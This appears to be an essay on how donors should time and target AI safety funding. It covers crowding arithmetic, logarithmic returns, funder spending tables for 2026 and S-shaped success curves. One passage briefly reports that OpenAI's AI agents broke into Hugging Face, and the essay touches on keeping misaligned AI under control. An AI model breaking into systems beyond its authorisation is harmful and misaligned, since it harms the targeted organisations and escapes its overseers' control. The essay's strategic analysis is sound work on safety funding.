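Philanthropic money can help at nearly every step. Charities draft model bills and campaign for them. They can pay experts to sit on standards committees, where companies send their own staff. They fund training for people whom regulators later hire, and research on what regulators should ask. Some also pay people to monitor the regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from advanced technology, publishes Uuk's newsletter. It also helps fund the publisher of Transformer, which quoted Uuk in its article on the AI Office's hiring. Donors who rely on this kind of reporting are therefore relying on a fairly small circle.

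The best evidence that such money changed a law comes from California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, was one of SB 1047's official sponsors, the outside groups that back a bill and often help write it. The bill failed, but it led to the expert group and SB 53, and then to laws in New York and Illinois that drew on SB 53. If the campaign made Wiener's first bill more likely, its donors can claim some credit for three state laws within about two and a half years. But Wiener might well have introduced a bill anyway, and other states were already considering AI rules.

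The European evidence is harder to interpret. Before ChatGPT existed, the Future of Life Institute argued for covering general-purpose systems, but lawmakers would probably have had to address them after ChatGPT's release anyway. During the postponement debate, civil society groups asked lawmakers to keep a rule that companies must register systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept it, but the EU's data protection authorities had also asked them to. The civil society groups opposed the postponement itself as well, but failed to stop it.

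Donors can also choose how ambitious a law to support. Suppose one option is a light law that takes two years, like those in the American states, and the other is a heavy law that takes 5.3 years, like the EU's general-purpose rules. Under Ord's forecast, spread evenly over the first five years, the light law has a 92% chance of being ready before transformative AI and the heavy law has a 79% chance. If both cost the same and are equally likely to pass, the heavy law is the better choice if it would do more than about 1.2 times as much good as the light one. For the donor who thinks a fast world is 80% likely, the chances are 68% and about 20%, so the heavy law would have to do more than three times as much good.

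Donors can avoid part of this trade-off by helping regulators whose laws have already passed. The AI Office already has its powers but is short of people who can test models, and Illinois needs competent auditors by 2028. A grant that trains testers or develops audit methods could be useful within a year or two. As with treaties, its value depends on whether somebody else would have paid for the work.

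## The crowding argument and its arithmetic

A grant to train testers for a regulator does little good if the regulator would soon have trained them anyway. According to the crowding argument, this worry applies to all safety work, because the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely a donation is to fund something that someone else would have funded later. Forethought expects other people's money to be spent more effectively on longer timelines, because governments and philanthropists will understand the problem better by then. Overall risk is also lower on those timelines, so any one donor has less of it to remove.

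If AI arrives in 2029, the only people who can help are those already working on the problem or able to start at once. A donor's money is then a larger share of all the money ever spent on it.

### Drawing ideas from an urn

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for philanthropists, illustrates why this happens in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). He compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that solves the problem. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, so each later draw is worth less. If AI is far off, people will get many more draws, and a researcher who finds a crucial idea today has probably only found it sooner than somebody else would have.

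Suppose other researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a particular idea. Paying for it today makes a difference only if nobody else would have found it before AI arrives. The chance of that is 59% if AI is five years away and 12% if it is twenty years away.

Dickens uses a simpler rule, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the years left. A dollar is then worth a quarter as much with twenty years left as with five. This amounts to assuming that other people's effort stays the same every year. If the field grows, the value drops more steeply. Dickens admits making up the rule without a strong justification. A better justification starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem.

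### Why unknown difficulty gives logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the arithmetic in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem has difficulty D, meaning that a total effort of D solves it and anything less achieves nothing. For problems such as fusion power or AI safety, people don't know D even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of effort has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

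Someone that unsure can treat every doubling as equally likely to contain the answer. D is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion. If D lies somewhere between a and b, the chance that a total effort x is enough is

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Take a to be $100 million and b to be $100 billion, which are made-up figures. That range is about ten doublings wide, so each doubling of total spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. These are logarithmic returns. The gain from one more dollar is the slope of the curve:

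P′(x) = 1 / [x × ln(b/a)]

Since ln(b/a) doesn't change with x, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/x. In the example, another $10 million adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success if everyone else spends $1 billion, and 0.014 points if they spend $10 billion.

Here x is total spending by the time AI arrives, including future spending. An extra dollar changes the outcome only if D lies in the tiny gap between the total without it and the total with it. If D is lower, others solve the problem without the donor, and if D is higher, the problem stays unsolved either way. Spending a dollar early therefore has no advantage in itself, because a dollar spent in 2026 adds as much to the total as one spent in 2040. An early dollar is worth more only if it brings in more effort later.

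The rule doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt gets the same 1/x from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard problems. If the problem may be impossible, the donor can multiply the result by the chance that it is possible, and the result is still proportional to 1/x.

The assumption of logarithmic returns fails when people know more about the problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls it "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to start from when one has nothing better. In the commenter's example, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have got a COVID vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The article itself mentions problems with linear returns, such as paying people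 to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each dollar removes about as much as the last until the pile is gone.

The rule also can't hold when x is very small, since it would make the first dollar infinitely valuable. Another commenter looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to give money to. Similarly, if AI progress is fast, total effort is low, but a shortage of researchers could mean that an extra dollar buys little.

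### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety consists of many problems, some much harder than others. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic for whole fields as well. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost around $10 million to solve as ones that cost around $1 million, and the two kinds are equally useful on average. If researchers solve the cheaper ones first, they then spend about ten times as much on the expensive ones for the same benefit.

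The history of research partly supports this. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. If effort grows exponentially and progress is steady, returns are logarithmic.

Returns to AI safety work may well fall more slowly than 1/x, because it is a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. Under a square root, ten times as much effort cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third, compared with a tenth under a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure, though, that counting top contributors is a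 good way to measure progress.

Returns also fall a little more slowly if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and so work on all of them at once. In a simple spreadsheet example with 100 problems, Cotton-Barratt found that doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal value by 1.4, whereas the 1/x rule would halve it. He thinks this is mostly an artefact, because the example has a fixed list of problems and real fields keep finding new ones.

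### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the 1/x rule to ask whether safety work should aim at early or late AI. "Early" meant that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035, which is a much longer period than the five years of a fast world. "Late" meant that it arrives in the 50 years after that. He left out the possibility that AI takes even longer, since work done today would probably matter less in that case.

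He built two models that err in opposite directions. The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of a unit of work on early AI, compared with a unit on late AI, is then

v_early / v_late = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

- p is the probability of each scenario.
- n is the relevance of work done now. It is probably higher for early AI, where Ord's nearsightedness matters less.
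- r is the total effort that each problem will receive before AI arrives, with less relevant work counting for less. The late scenario goes on top because an extra unit is worth 1/r.

The growth model assumes that earlier work is what causes later work, and that effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. Raising the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, 1% more effort adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small. Crowding drops out, because the extra contribution has grown as fast as everyone else's. The only other thing that matters is h, the amount of work each problem has already had, since a unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

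v_early / v_late = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

For the inputs, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to guess.

| Ratio | Number of guesses | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8, after a discussion | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work now, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by arrival, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
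| Effort so far, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

In the direct-value model, work on early AI is about three times as valuable as work on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). In the growth model, it is about two-thirds as valuable (0.22 × 3 = 0.66). Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is probably in between.

These results rest on a few guesses made in 2015 without data. The direct-value model gives 0.12 when the lowest guesses are combined and 153 when the highest are, and the growth model runs from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt warns that using someone else's estimates could reverse the answer. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly support giving more attention to early AI. He also thinks people avoid work on early AI because they hate looking silly, as someone who spends twenty years preparing for AI that never comes probably will.

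The guess about probability is now the most out of date. Ord forecasts about a 37% chance of transformative AI by 2035, which makes early AI at least 0.6 times as likely as late AI. With the other guesses unchanged, the direct-value model now gives 9 and the growth model 1.8, so both favour work on AI that arrives by 2035. But the other guesses should have changed too. Only nine years remain instead of twenty, and many people now work on the assumption that AI is close, so early AI is surely less neglected than it was.

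### What moves the answer

The exponent in the returns affects the result as much as the guesses do. Cotton-Barratt notes that the result depends quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption. The table keeps the 2015 medians and changes only how fast the value of a dollar falls as total effort x grows.

| Value of an extra dollar | Where the exponent comes from | Ten times the effort divides the value by | Early work relative to late work |
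|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x^0.375 | Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1/x^0.5 | Square-root returns in new fields | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1/x | Logarithmic returns | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1/x² | The steepest curve Dickens finds plausible | 100 | 33 |

GiveWell recommends charities, mostly in global health. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used the exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell but treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Many health charities repeat the same task, so they are a poor guide to research, but they may be a better guide to repeatable safety work, such as testing each new AI model. Dickens argues for a steeper curve because the chance of success can't go above 100%.

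Uncertainty about crowding also strengthens the case for late AI. Since an extra dollar is worth 1/r, a donor who is unsure how much effort there will be should average 1/r, not r. Cotton-Barratt mentions this, but his colleagues gave single ratios. Suppose early AI gets 1 unit of effort, and late AI has equal odds of getting 1 unit, because a market crash has driven everybody else away, or 19 units. The average for late AI is 10 units, the same as the median guess, but the average of 1/r is 0.53, not 0.1. The direct-value ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.6, which favors work on late AI. A donor should therefore care a lot about slow worlds in which nobody else works on the problem, even if they are a minority.

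### How crowded is a slow world?

Some people think the gap in effort is far larger than ten to one. In a 2022 online discussion about whether safety researchers should work in universities or industry, one participant argued that if the safety community kept growing at the same pace, a world with 20 years left might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five years left. Neglectedness alone would then make an impact on the five-year world 1,000 times as important.

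For 15 extra years to multiply the total by almost 1,000, it has to grow by 58% a year.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Total effort with 20 years left, relative to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low end of Forethought's range for effective altruism | 4 |
| 21% | Technical safety staff since 2010 | 17 |
| 25% | High end of Forethought's range | 28 |
| 40% | All safety staff, 2022 to 2025 | 160 |
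| 50% | Safety papers at leading conferences, 2022 to 2025 | 440 |
| 58% | What the 2022 estimate needs | Almost 1,000 |

These ratios include past effort. If only work from now on counts, the ratio is about 9 at 10% growth and 42 at 25%.

The estimate isn't absurd for the last few years, but it is hard to believe for the next twenty. If the 1,100 full-time staff of 2025 grew by 58% a year, they would number about ten million by 2045. Total effort might still rise a thousandfold, because money can grow faster than staff and AI systems could do much of the work, but that growth would have to come from something other than training people.

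The same participant's overall guess was much lower, with an impact on the world losing about nine-tenths of its value per decade of delay because neglectedness falls by a factor of 20 while tractability doubles. A factor of 20 per decade requires growth of 35% a year and compounds to about 90 over 15 years, not 1,000. Another participant guessed that each decade of delay divides the value by three to five in total. If all of that came from crowding, the field would be growing by 12% to 17% a year, which is within Forethought's range.

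Even the low figures matter to a donor. Someone who shares Ord's estimate of a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years thinks a slow world is four times as likely as a fast one. If a slow world gets four times the effort, that offsets its higher likelihood, and a dollar of direct work is worth about the same aimed at either world. If it gets 28 times the effort, the dollar is worth about seven times as much aimed at the fast world.

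### When early money beats the crowd

So far this counts only direct work, which adds a dollar's worth of effort for each dollar spent. Field-building is supposed to add more. Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on direct work for a fast world, where total effort is X_fast, or on something that will have grown into M dollars' worth of effort by the time AI arrives in a slow world, where total effort is X_slow. Under the 1/x rule, the slow-world grant is better if

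p_slow × M / X_slow > p_fast × 1 / X_fast

which is the same as

M > (p_fast / p_slow) × (X_slow / X_fast)

If the donor thinks the two worlds are equally likely, early spending on the slow world is the better choice when M, the factor by which that spending multiplies, is greater than the ratio of total effort in the slow world to total effort in the fast one. This condition explains why Cotton-Barratt's models give different answers. M is 1 in the direct-value model, while in the growth model it grows as fast as everything else.

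Which is closer to the truth depends on why the field grows. Growth is endogenous if earlier spending on the field caused it, and exogenous if it would have happened anyway. Suppose AI safety grows by 25% a year, so that a 20-year world gets 28 times the effort of a five-year world. A grant made today takes three years to produce people who can train others, and then compounds for 17 years. If all the growth is endogenous, the grant multiplies by 44, more than the 28 it needs. If only half is, the grant grows by 12.5% a year and multiplies by 7.4, about a quarter of what it needs.

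The next table shows the yearly growth a grant must cause by itself to break even, if the delay is again three years and every slow world is treated as a 20-year one.

| Donor's chance of a fast world | If the field grows 10% a year | If the field grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 50% | 9% | 22% |
| 80% | 18% | 32% |

If fast and slow worlds are equally likely, nearly nine-tenths of the field's growth has to be endogenous. A donor who thinks a fast world is 80% likely would need a grant that grows faster than the field, which an exceptional grant might do but an average one can't. For a donor who thinks a fast world is 20% likely, a grant only has to keep its value if the field grows at 10%, but about half the growth has to be endogenous if the field grows at 25%.

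Nobody has measured how much of the growth in AI safety was caused by earlier philanthropy. Fellowships have clearly caused some of it, but many of the new safety papers come from universities and companies that may not have needed philanthropic money to start this work. Public events that no donor paid for also matter, such as the release of ChatGPT, which led European lawmakers to write rules for general-purpose models.

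According to the same comment that used the COVID vaccine as an example, early work can be valuable because it spurs later spending, which may restore something like logarithmic returns even when the early money can't solve the problem directly. But in a pandemic, governments were going to spend far more than $2 million on vaccines whatever the first researchers did. If AI safety is like that, and governments spend heavily once the danger is obvious, a recruit whom a donor pays for in 2026 will be a negligible part of the field by 2040.

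Early money can still have a multiplier effect in that case if it changes how the later money is spent. Cotton-Barratt's r counts only relevant effort, so a large government programme that pays for the wrong research does little to crowd anyone out. Suppose a $1 million grant trains the people who later run a $1 billion programme, and they make an additional 1% of its budget useful. This adds $10 million of effort, so M is 10. With even odds, that multiplier outweighs the crowding effect if the field grows by 10% a year, but not if it grows by 25%.

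## Who else would pay: governments, AI companies and large donors

If AI progress is slow, how crowded AI safety funding becomes depends on who else is willing to pay and when their money arrives. A few years ago, one foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, made most of the large grants for AI safety. Several much larger fortunes have appeared since then, nearly all of them held as shares in AI companies.

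### What each funder spends

| Source of money | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million (2024) | Over $1 billion (expected for 2026) | 6 times in two years |
| OpenAI Foundation: grants to all causes | $41 million (2025) | $1 billion (approved in the eight months to December 2026) | 24 times |
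| Anthropic's founders: pledged wealth, for any cause | About $21 billion (January 2026) | $112 billion (November 2026) | 5 times in ten months |
| Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute | £15 million (July 2025) | Over £27 million (February 2026) | 1.8 times in seven months |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI developers and philanthropists | – | Over $10 million (since late 2023) | Unknown |

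The rows measure different things, so adding them up would be a mistake.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from the second half of 2026, has the clearest figures. The foundation committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. But grantees spend a commitment over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. If the foundation committed $1 billion in 2026 and the average grant lasted two years, grantees would receive about $675 million that year. These figures seem to leave out the foundation's work on AI policy, and they do leave out biosecurity, where grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

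The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer. It had $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it a claim on OpenAI's shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation has paid out several hundred million of the $1 billion it approved this year.

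Only a small part of that is for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has announced $100 million for life sciences and more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Another $50 million goes to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Its AI Resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, was finalising more than $130 million in grants in mid-2026 (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The programme covers biological threats, cyber-attacks, young people's use of AI and the safety of AI models. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million. In August the foundation was still advertising for its first grantmaker in that area (OpenAI Foundation, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*). It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience together,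 but *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) gives no date for spending it.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, making the pledge worth about $21 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion, based on the price at which Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its 5,300 employees may give too, and the company matches their donations of shares (América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*).

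This money is not committed to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for it, and at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children. Donors may take decades to give the money away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL's reporters that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But even a small share would matter. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would match everything Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

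Public funding for safety research is much smaller. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the Alignment Project's first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Its £27 million is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. That figure excludes the Institute's own costs, which probably include tens of millions of pounds a year in pay, as well as spending by other governments' institutes and the EU's AI Office.

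Spending on AI companies' own safety teams is the hardest to estimate. The companies don't publish budgets for these teams, and it isn't obvious what such a budget should include, because training that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. The companies give little to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the developers' joint fund at over $10 million, including contributions from philanthropists. Promises about internal resources are also unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on superhuman AI, and ten months later it disbanded the team. Donors judging how crowded the field is therefore have to guess the size of what may be its largest source of funding.

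### Larger funders did not wait

The crowding argument depends on other funders needing time to arrive, but some arrived in 2026, while AI progress was fast. Coefficient Giving's two reasons for spending faster are that transformative AI may come within a few years and that new donors may soon enter the field. It has also sped up its decisions. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

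All this makes a fast world less neglected. If Coefficient Giving kept committing money at its 2026 rate for five years, the total would be about $5 billion, compared with $840 million at its 2024 rate. Under the 1/x rule, and ignoring all other funders, another dollar in a fast world would do about a sixth as much good as it would at the 2024 rate. It might do even less because people are scarcer than money. A billion dollars a year is about $900,000 for each person who worked full-time in the field in 2025. Some of it will pay for computing power, but Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

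If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the new wealth will come too late because it will still be in shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The OpenAI Foundation took eight months to approve grants worth 0.6% of its assets. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the Alignment Project's grants, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". By 2040 the owners of this wealth will have had time to spend it, so AI safety could have much more funding if progress is slow.

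The incidents of 2026 also brought in money, but little of it went to safety research. In September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations such as water utilities and local governments defend themselves against cyber-attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* links the pledge to growing scrutiny of the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the pledge is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. The credit probably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion to provide, and may win it customers. Protecting utilities from cyber-attacks is useful, but it doesn't help anyone keep a misaligned AI under control.

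Redwood's grant is more closely connected to the Hugging Face attack, since Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate it. The attack may have made the grant easier to approve, though Coefficient Giving describes the grant as part of a wider effort to get grantees to propose bigger plans.

Governments mostly responded with rules. An American executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of AI models by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October OpenAI told California's governor that it would support mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits. Such rules can raise spending without a public budget. The Illinois law, for example, will make developers pay for audits. But an auditor hired to check one company's compliance is unlikely to work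 on problems that today's models don't have yet.

### A bust and a pause have different funders

The table compares other people's spending in a fast world that lasts five years and three slow worlds that last 15 years, each slow for a different reason. Spending in 2026 counts as 1 unit, the totals include only spending after 2026, and the growth rates are made up.

| World | Path of other people's spending | Total | Value of an extra dollar under the 1/x rule |
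|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Grows 25% a year for 5 years | 10 | 1 |
| Slow because AI is hard | Grows 10% a year | 35 | 0.3 |
| Slow because of deliberate restraint | Grows 25% a year | 137 | 0.07 |
| Slow because of a bust | Grows 25% a year for 2 years, falls by 80%, then stays flat | 7 | 1.5 |

After a bust, other people spend less in 15 years than they would in five years of fast progress, and an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much as in the fast world. If the three slow worlds are equally likely, an extra dollar in a slow world is worth on average about 0.6 times as much as in the fast world, and four-fifths of that average comes from the bust.

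An AI bust is plausible enough for donors to plan for. In early November OpenAI raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and hoped to bring the round to $20 billion. It had planned to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, but cut its target as AI shares fell (Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026)). Anthropic still reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading later that month.

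But an 80% fall in spending may be too pessimistic. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, roughly its value in January. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has given a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. So a crash on that scale would leave plenty of money in theory, and the bigger question would be whether its owners still wanted to spend it on AI safety rather than on other causes, such as malaria nets. A deeper crash could also wipe out some companies, along with any pledges of their shares.

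Deliberate restraint could also make AI donors poorer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up on AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. A long halt could also make the OpenAI Foundation much poorer, because its assets are almost all OpenAI shares. Governments would then have to pay for most safety work, and they would probably start with what an agreement to limit AI needs, such as inspectors, monitoring equipment and tests of the models that are still allowed. Private money for safety could be scarce even if total spending were high.

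### Does public money replace private giving?

If government funding for AI safety led private donors to give less, total funding under slow AI progress would rise by less than government budgets suggest. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found in 2011 that each dollar of government grants cut private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because charities put less effort into fundraising after getting a grant. A 2017 review by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that results depended heavily on the method. Private giving fell by an average of 64 cents per public dollar in experiments but rose by about 6 cents in real-world data.

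If the 75-cent figure held for AI safety, a $500 million government programme would raise total spending by only $125 million. That seems unlikely, because much of the field's money comes from a few foundations that look for projects themselves, so the field depends less on charities' fundraising. Coefficient Giving, which expects new donors, has also responded by giving more now, not less, so that organisations are ready to use the new money. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

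Suppose a $20 million grant lets a research group expand in time to use $100 million from Anthropic donors in 2028, and the $100 million would otherwise have gone to projects half as useful. The grant adds $20 million of useful work directly and another $50 million by improving how the later money is spent, so each early dollar produces $3.50 of useful work. Unlike most field-building, this could produce results soon enough to help if AI progress is fast.

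### Early money as a guide for later money

The UK AI Security Institute is the best example within AI safety of donors' grants influencing later government spending. When the British government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, a few small nonprofits were already testing whether AI models had dangerous abilities. That September, the taskforce that became the Institute named its first outside partners, including METR (then ARC Evals) and the Center for AI Safety. Philanthropists had funded both. Donors probably did little to cause the £100 million, since ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, but their grants let officials buy expertise straight away. The grants probably also made it more likely that testing for dangerous capabilities became the Institute's main work.

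The Institute has since attracted private money, and public spending made that giving easier. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million in February, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI explained that the Institute already had a process for making grants and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed, and said the gift would increase the number of projects without affecting which ones the Institute chose.

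People also move from public to private jobs, so total spending is a poor measure of how much extra work gets done. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the Institute's chief scientist. Resolution will have over four times as much money as the whole Alignment Project, but hiring Irving didn't add a researcher to the field.

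Outside AI, private money has sometimes attracted much larger sums. In 1999 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years to start Gavi, which buys vaccines for children in poor countries. In June 2020 Gavi raised $8.8 billion for its next five years. The foundation gave $1.6 billion of that and governments gave most of the rest, so other donors put in $4.50 for each dollar from Gates. Governments would have spent some of this money on vaccines anyway, so the foundation attracted less than $4.50 for each dollar it gave. But its early money also created the organisation through which governments gave this money.

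It is easier to persuade governments to fund vaccines than AI safety. Vaccines were known to work before Gavi existed, and a finance minister could count the children who got them. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably a test of what a model can do, which may be why the British government funded such tests first. A donor who wants to guide later public spending probably needs to have a finished method or a trained team ready before officials decide what to fund.

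### What would stay unfunded

Even if slow AI progress brings in many more funders, work that threatens the main ones could still be short of money. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, would lose most of its assets if a campaign for a long halt to AI development succeeded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January that other nonprofits were worried about the foundation's independence. Campaigns for strict limits, lawsuits against AI companies, investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers could struggle to get money from funders linked to those companies. Some Anthropic employees may pay for such work, especially once they have sold their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that large sums of Anthropic money could go to nonprofits connected to effective altruism, some of which are willing to criticise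 AI companies. Governments are unlikely to make up the shortfall, since few pay people to lobby for new laws.

Governments also have little reason to fund scrutiny of themselves. Forethought worries that a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country, and longer timelines give governments more time to adopt AI systems that would make this easier. A government that pays for tests of a company's chatbot may be much less willing to fund an outside study of how its own army or police use AI. Private donors may therefore matter more for this kind of work as public budgets grow.

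AI safety work that involves both the United States and China may stay neglected for political reasons. Forethought thinks building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable on longer timelines, because it takes many years and Chinese developers are more likely to be in the lead by then. But Western governments will probably hesitate to pay Chinese researchers, and American companies treat China as a rival. In November Caroline Zier, who works on national security at OpenAI, urged American negotiators to think carefully about what they would get in return for sharing information with China. Private foundations have more freedom to fund this work, although a grant in China could harm their reputation in Washington.

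Theoretical research used to be the standard example of neglected work, because it takes years and yields no product. It has been less neglected since the grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute. But both grants came from Coefficient Giving, so the funding could disappear if that one foundation changed its priorities.

Small projects may also miss out. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from this year, and it says staff time is its main constraint. A grantmaker with a billion dollars to spend and too few staff has little reason to devote a week to evaluating a $50,000 proposal. More donors won't solve this unless some bring people who can judge small projects.

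After a bust, the work most likely to go unfunded would be ordinary research by people already trained in the field, because their employers could no longer pay them. A donor who still had money could keep a good team together by paying its salaries, which would be much cheaper than training a new team when interest in AI returned.

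## If fast worlds are nearly hopeless: the S-shaped curve of success

Fast worlds appeal to donors mainly because little of anyone else's money would arrive in time, but success in those worlds may be nearly impossible. If safety research is so far behind that transformative AI in 2030 would almost certainly end in disaster, another million dollars for that world might raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.1001%. A slow world would get more money from other donors, but people could still succeed there. On this argument, a donor should fund work that would help if progress is slow, even if fast progress is more likely.

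Some of the people who have worked on the problem longest are this pessimistic. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, thought it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, 2024). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has long pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. As effort grows, the chance stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply, and then levels off near one. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert says that if a start-up rushed its product to market, its chance of building a secure system could drop tenfold and "go all the way from 0.0% to 0.0%".

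### When extra effort is wasted

The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that each extra dollar does more good than the one before it, at least until success comes within reach. Logarithmic returns rule this out because the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/x, however small the chance of success. In the earlier $100 million to $100 billion example, the chance of success is 10% at total spending of $200 million and 67% at $10 billion, but an extra dollar does fifty times as much good at $200 million.

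To see when returns increase, suppose the chance of success is

P(x) = 1 / [1 + (m/x)^k]

where x is total effort, m is the effort that gives an even chance, and k sets how sharply the chance rises around m. An extra dollar is then worth kP(1 − P)/x. While P is small, this is roughly proportional to x^(k−1), so it grows with effort only if k is greater than 1. That takes a donor who sees more than about a 52% chance that the difficulty lies between a third of m and three times m, which is a tenfold range. That is well above the 30% limit in Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance. So anyone who thinks extra effort is wasted in a fast world is claiming to know fairly well how hard AI safety is, and that five years of work will fall far short.

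### A worked example

Now suppose a donor does know that much. Let S stand for preparedness, a single measure of how ready people are when AI arrives, and let the chance of success be

Q(S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S−5))

| Preparedness S | Chance of success | Value of a small gain in S, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 95% | 0.045 |
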